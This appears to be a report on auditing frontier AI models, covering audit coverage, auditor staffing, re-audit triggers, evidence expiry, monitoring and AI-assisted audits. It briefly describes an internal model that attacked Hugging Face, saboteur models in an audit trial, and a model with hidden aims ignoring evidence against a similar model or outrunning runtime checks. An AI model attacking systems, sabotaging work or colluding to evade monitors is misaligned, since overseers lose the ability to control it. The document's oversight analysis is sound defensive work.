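Developers sometimes change models by mistake. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company accidentally shortened GPT-5.2's thinking time in one setting on 10 January and did not restore it until 4 February. Anyone who tested that setting in between may have underestimated the model. In September, three days after releasing two new models, OpenAI fixed a fault in how they processed images and advised customers to rerun any evaluations that used images.

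New tools can matter more than new weights. On 24 June, Gemini 3.5 Flash gained the ability to operate a computer, according to a copy of Google's notices published by Tech Dev Notes (2026). The model had been generally available for five weeks. In October, Anthropic began letting some agents write programs that run many other agents in stages. An auditor who had tested agents only one at a time would know little about what such a group might do.

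Safeguards change too. Anthropic revised its system card for Fable 5 two days after release because the first edition described an initial version of the safeguards against using the model to develop rival AI. A later edition (Anthropic, 2026) corrected the summary's rating of alignment risk, which had been given as "low" for 16 days, to "very low", to match the body of the document.

The most serious gap in auditing is models that never appear in release notes. According to Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model*, the model that attacked Hugging Face was an internal research model, so an auditor who waited for OpenAI to announce it would never have audited it.

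### How long a model goes unaudited

Audit coverage is the share of models, versions, uses and risks that auditors have examined while people are using them. Suppose a company releases a new model every eight weeks and an audit takes six. If the auditor starts on release day, each model is unaudited for six of the eight weeks it is the newest, or 75% of that time. If the auditor gets access four weeks before release, the audit ends two weeks after release and the unaudited share falls to 25%. With six weeks of early access, the audit ends by release day and the unaudited share falls to zero.

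Real gaps between releases give similar results. GPT-5.4 was OpenAI's newest model for 50 days, so a six-week audit that began on its release day would have left it unaudited for 84% of that time. Anthropic replaced Fable 5 after 84 days, so the same audit would have left it unaudited for 50% of that time. An eleven-week audit of Fable 5.1 would have ended eight days after Fable 5.2 came out.

Four weeks of early access is realistic, since companies may already give American government testers up to 30 days. But a company may still be changing the model during those weeks, so the auditor has to repeat some tests on the finished version. A late change could invalidate much of the auditor's work.

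The calculation also starts at release, though employees may have used the model for months by then. Suppose they use it for eight weeks before customers do. Even with four weeks of early access, the auditor finishes ten weeks into the model's sixteen weeks of use, so the model is unaudited for 63% of that time rather than 25%. To shorten the unaudited period, the auditor would have to start before most employees begin using the model.

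### How many auditors it would take

Suppose six developers each release six models a year, and each audit takes 30 person-weeks, such as five people working for six weeks. The 36 audits would take 1,080 person-weeks, which would occupy 24 full-time auditors working 45 weeks a year. METR's eleven-week assessment at Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks, so 30 is plausible for a serious project. However, METR was studying the pace of research, not auditing a model.

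| Depth of each audit | Person-weeks per audit | Person-weeks a year | Full-time auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person for three weeks | 3 | 108 | 2 or 3 |
| Five people for six weeks | 30 | 1,080 | 24 |
| Ten people for twelve weeks | 120 | 4,320 | 96 |

The number of releases matters as much as the depth of each audit. If six developers each released about 17 models a year, Anthropic's recent rate, spending 30 person-weeks on each audit would require 68 auditors in total.

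Even 68 is far fewer than the few hundred people who already do such work, but specialists could still run short. If each of the 36 audits needs six person-weeks from someone who understands biological weapons, that work alone would occupy nearly five of these experts full time.

Releases also bunch together. Anthropic and OpenAI both released models on 22 September, and each released another within a week. If all six developers released a model on the same day, their auditors would need 30 people at once, six more than the yearly average.

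The estimate leaves out the work of inventing new tests. Krywko reported that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Tests can quickly become too easy. In 2026, models completed the AI Security Institute's older simulated network and then its harder one. An auditor who never builds new tests will eventually give every model full marks and be unable to tell them apart.

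### Auditing what changes slowly

Much of what an auditor examines does not change with each model. Brundage and colleagues propose checking the things that change quickly more often than those that change slowly. They think a deep check once or twice a year can cover a company's management, safety culture, security and release rules. Training runs, new models and incidents would each prompt a separate review, and software would continuously monitor the model's public behaviour and settings.

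This could save a lot of work. Suppose an auditor spends 60 person-weeks a year on a company's process and only ten on each of its six models. The total would be 120 person-weeks per company instead of 180, so the six developers would need 16 auditors instead of 24. The annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028 would provide some of the evidence about the company's process.

But if the company's test of whether a model will help with biological weapons is too easy, every model will pass it, and an auditor who misses that fault will be wrong about all six. The short check of each model should therefore include at least one test that the company did not design.

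Auditors can also review the design of a test before the model exists. The Frontier Model Forum says such reviews are most valuable early, while the company can still improve the test. If an auditor does two weeks of a six-week audit in an earlier month and has four weeks of access before release, it can finish the audit by release day.

### Saving the deepest work for the riskiest models

Models also differ in how much scrutiny they need. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that checking a few of the developer's results may be enough for a model far below any danger threshold. For a model near or above one, it suggests that outsiders also use their own methods.

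Suppose auditors spend 30 person-weeks on each of a company's six models, or 180 in total. If they instead spend 60 on each of the two riskiest models and ten on each of the other four, the total falls to 160 even though the riskiest models get twice as much attention.

It is hard to decide which models can safely receive a shorter audit. The company is usually the first to know how close a model is to a threshold, and it learns this from its own tests. If those tests are weak, a dangerous model could receive the shorter audit. The auditor should therefore choose a few tests to run on every model before agreeing to a shorter audit, and should fully audit a random sample of the models judged safe. These checks might reveal that a company had misjudged its models.

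### When to check again

The U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a company deploys a model, one that makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Its examples are adding a feature, letting customers train the model further and releasing the model's weights.

This definition is circular, because a company has to know whether a change needs an assessment before it can tell whether the change counts as a substantial modification. The Under Secretary for AI Security would have 180 days after the bill became law to write clearer criteria. The definition also covers only models that the company makes available to others. Giving new tools to a model that only the company's employees use would not count, though an IVO might examine the change in a regular assessment.

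Brundage and colleagues say there is no agreement yet on how large a change should prompt a new certification. A practical rule is to repeat any test whose earlier findings the change could make false.

| Change | Example | Fresh check |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | GPT-6 Astra succeeds GPT-5.6 | Tests of every dangerous ability |
| New tool | Gemini 3.5 Flash can operate a computer | Tests in which the model takes actions |
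| New safeguard | Anthropic revises Fable 5's safeguards | Attacks on the revised version |
| New setting | OpenAI changes GPT-5.2's thinking time | Tests whose earlier results were near a threshold |
| Redirected name | Google answers Gemini 2.5 Pro requests with Gemini 3.8 Flash | Confirmation of which audit, if any, covers the new model |
| Wider internal use | The imaginary developer Rowan lets its agents edit security software | Tests of monitoring before the agents start |

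Small changes can add up without setting off a trigger. Suppose a company must call its auditor when a model's score on a weapons test rises by five points. It then makes ten updates that each raise the score by two. If the company compares each update with the one before, it never has to call the auditor, even though the score rises by 20 points. If it compares each update with the version the auditor last examined, it has to call after the third.

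Companies also have a reason to describe a change as minor. Brundage and colleagues want them to warn auditors about changes in advance, but an auditor should not have to rely on those warnings. An embedded assessor could read the company's change log and choose some of the changes labeled minor to test.

### Reusing old evidence and letting it expire

Auditors can reuse some work from earlier audits. For example, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights, so one set of tests without safeguards can show what both could do. If auditors can reuse 12 of the 30 person-weeks each audit takes, the six developers need about 14 auditors instead of 24.

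In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz skimmed the parts of a 319-page system card that had not changed much, having recently read similar cards for three other Anthropic models. This is sensible for a commentator, but an auditor has to establish that those parts are the same.

Auditors assessing a new model can reuse old evidence of danger more reliably than old evidence of safety. If one model could help make a biological weapon, its more capable successor probably can too, but a model's failure at a task is much weaker evidence that its successor will also fail. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into the AI Security Institute's harder network, but GPT-6 Astra, which came out eight weeks later, almost always did.

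Audit conclusions should therefore expire. Brundage and colleagues propose that each one state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and its safety settings, and cease to be valid when those conditions no longer hold. In aviation, an organisation must similarly seek an amendment to its approval if changes mean it no longer meets the requirements, but AI companies change their products far more often.

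Each conclusion in an audit report needs its own expiry date. A conclusion about the newest model might last eight weeks, while one about who may approve a release could last a year. Rowan's auditor might say that its finding on review times holds until 31 March unless Rowan first changes the monitoring software or doubles the number of agents.

When an audit's conclusion expires, customers know to be careful but have no new evidence. If auditors fall behind, most conclusions about current models could be out of date at any given time. Auditors should then publish what has changed in each model since its audit. Customers might reasonably keep relying on an old report if only the model's writing style has changed, but they should not if the model can now operate a computer.

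### Watching between audits

Automated monitoring can reveal a bad change within days, sooner than a periodic audit could be relied on to catch it. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after introducing it, because monitoring tools had detected an increase in content flags.

Outsiders could do some of this. An auditor might send the public model the same 500 harmful requests every day and record how many it refuses. If it normally refuses 95%, the daily figure will usually vary by chance between about 93% and 97%. The auditor would easily notice a fall to 90% but would need many days of results to confirm a fall to 94.5%.

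The method detects changes only in what it measures, so a count of refusals would not reveal that a model had become better at planning an attack. The company or the model might also come to recognise the requests, so the auditor should replace some of them regularly. An outsider with an ordinary account cannot monitor a model that only employees use.

Companies can watch more closely from the inside. OpenAI checks some work by GPT-6 Astra agents for signs of misalignment, and a check can raise an alert or stop a conversation for review. The checks run while the agent works and don't hold up each action, so a fast agent might do harm before a check finishes. An auditor could plant test cases, as Rowan's auditor did, to find out how often checks finish too late.

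### Can AI agents do the auditing?

AI agents can read far more records than people can, but in trials they have missed too many hidden faults to work alone. Even with the best tool, the AI investigator in *AuditBench* succeeded in only 58% of attempts. The automated tool in Anthropic's trial with deliberate saboteurs did much better when a researcher worked with it.

That trial suggests that a person and an AI agent together can do a useful check cheaply, but it covered only five models. The researcher caught all three saboteurs and raised no false alarm about the other two models. With so few models, the true detection rate could be as low as 37% and the true false-alarm rate as high as 78% (one-sided 95% confidence bounds).

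False alarms matter most when an agent reads huge numbers of records. Suppose a million log entries include 100 dangerous ones, and an agent catches 58 of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless entries, or about 10,000. Only about one flag in 173 would be correct. At five minutes per entry, people would need about 21 weeks of work to check the flags, compared with about 2,080 weeks to read everything. The agent would save 99% of the labour but miss 42 dangerous entries.

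Some searches are impractical without AI. Anthropic's search for break-ins by its models left 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. Reviewing them at one minute each would have taken 85 people a year.

But Claude was reviewing the conduct of Claude models. A model may share the blind spots of the model it checks, and one with hidden aims could ignore evidence against a model like itself. The developer also controls the tool, so it could change the model during an audit, cut off the auditor's access or read the auditor's questions.

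The danger extends to everyday controls. Since October, OpenAI has let customers use a model to approve or refuse an agent's requests to use tools. An auditor who used the same model to judge those decisions might repeat its mistakes.

A rival company's model would have different weaknesses from the developer's own, but sending it confidential logs could leak secrets. An auditor could instead run a freely available model on the developer's machines, though it might be less capable. The auditor should keep its chosen model unchanged during the audit and plant known faults to measure how many the model misses. People should also read a random sample of what the model passed as safe. If only the developer's own model is good enough for the job, the report should disclose this and give the results of those checks.

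### Should companies wait for the audit?

The surest way to prevent customers from using an unaudited model is to make the company hold it back until the audit is complete. In the eight-week example, with four weeks of early access, this would delay each model's release by two weeks. The company could still release a model every eight weeks if its engineers worked on the next one during the delay.

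This rule would not cover use inside the company and might prolong it, since a company that cannot yet sell a finished model may have its own staff use the model in the meantime. A check would also be needed before employees give the model wide access. At OpenAI, an outsider could verify the alignment check that Astra models already have to pass at that stage.

Companies also hold models back voluntarily. OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to add safety tests after concluding that its hacking abilities might be critical, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It then released the model to a limited set of organisations and promised it to paying customers "in the coming days". A few days is too short for much outside auditing, but a four-week limited release would give an auditor time to work while some users already benefited from the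 model.

There are good arguments against delaying a release for an audit. Security teams may need a new model quickly to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Mythos took 31 minutes to write an attack on a known flaw in Windows. If attackers can get a similar model elsewhere, delay could hurt defenders more than attackers. The new model may also be safer than the one customers use in the meantime. And an auditor whose work costs the client millions of dollars a day will feel pressure to finish early.

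However, some harm is permanent. A company can withdraw a chatbot, but it cannot recall published weights or undo a pandemic, so an audit that finds the danger afterwards can at best prevent future disasters.

Whether a release should wait for an audit can be roughly calculated. Suppose the new model is worth $100 million a week more to its users than the old one, so a two-week wait costs $200 million. Suppose also that the model could cause a $1 trillion disaster, and that the audit would prevent half of such disasters. Waiting is then worth the cost if the chance of disaster is above one in 2,500. If the chance is one in a million, waiting costs 400 times what it saves.

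Nobody can measure these chances precisely, but they differ enough to support a rule. Companies should wait for the audit when a model may have crossed a danger threshold, as OpenAI thought Astra might have, but could release routine updates under close monitoring. The company should not be the only judge of which updates are routine, since it loses money by waiting and a disaster would mostly harm other people.
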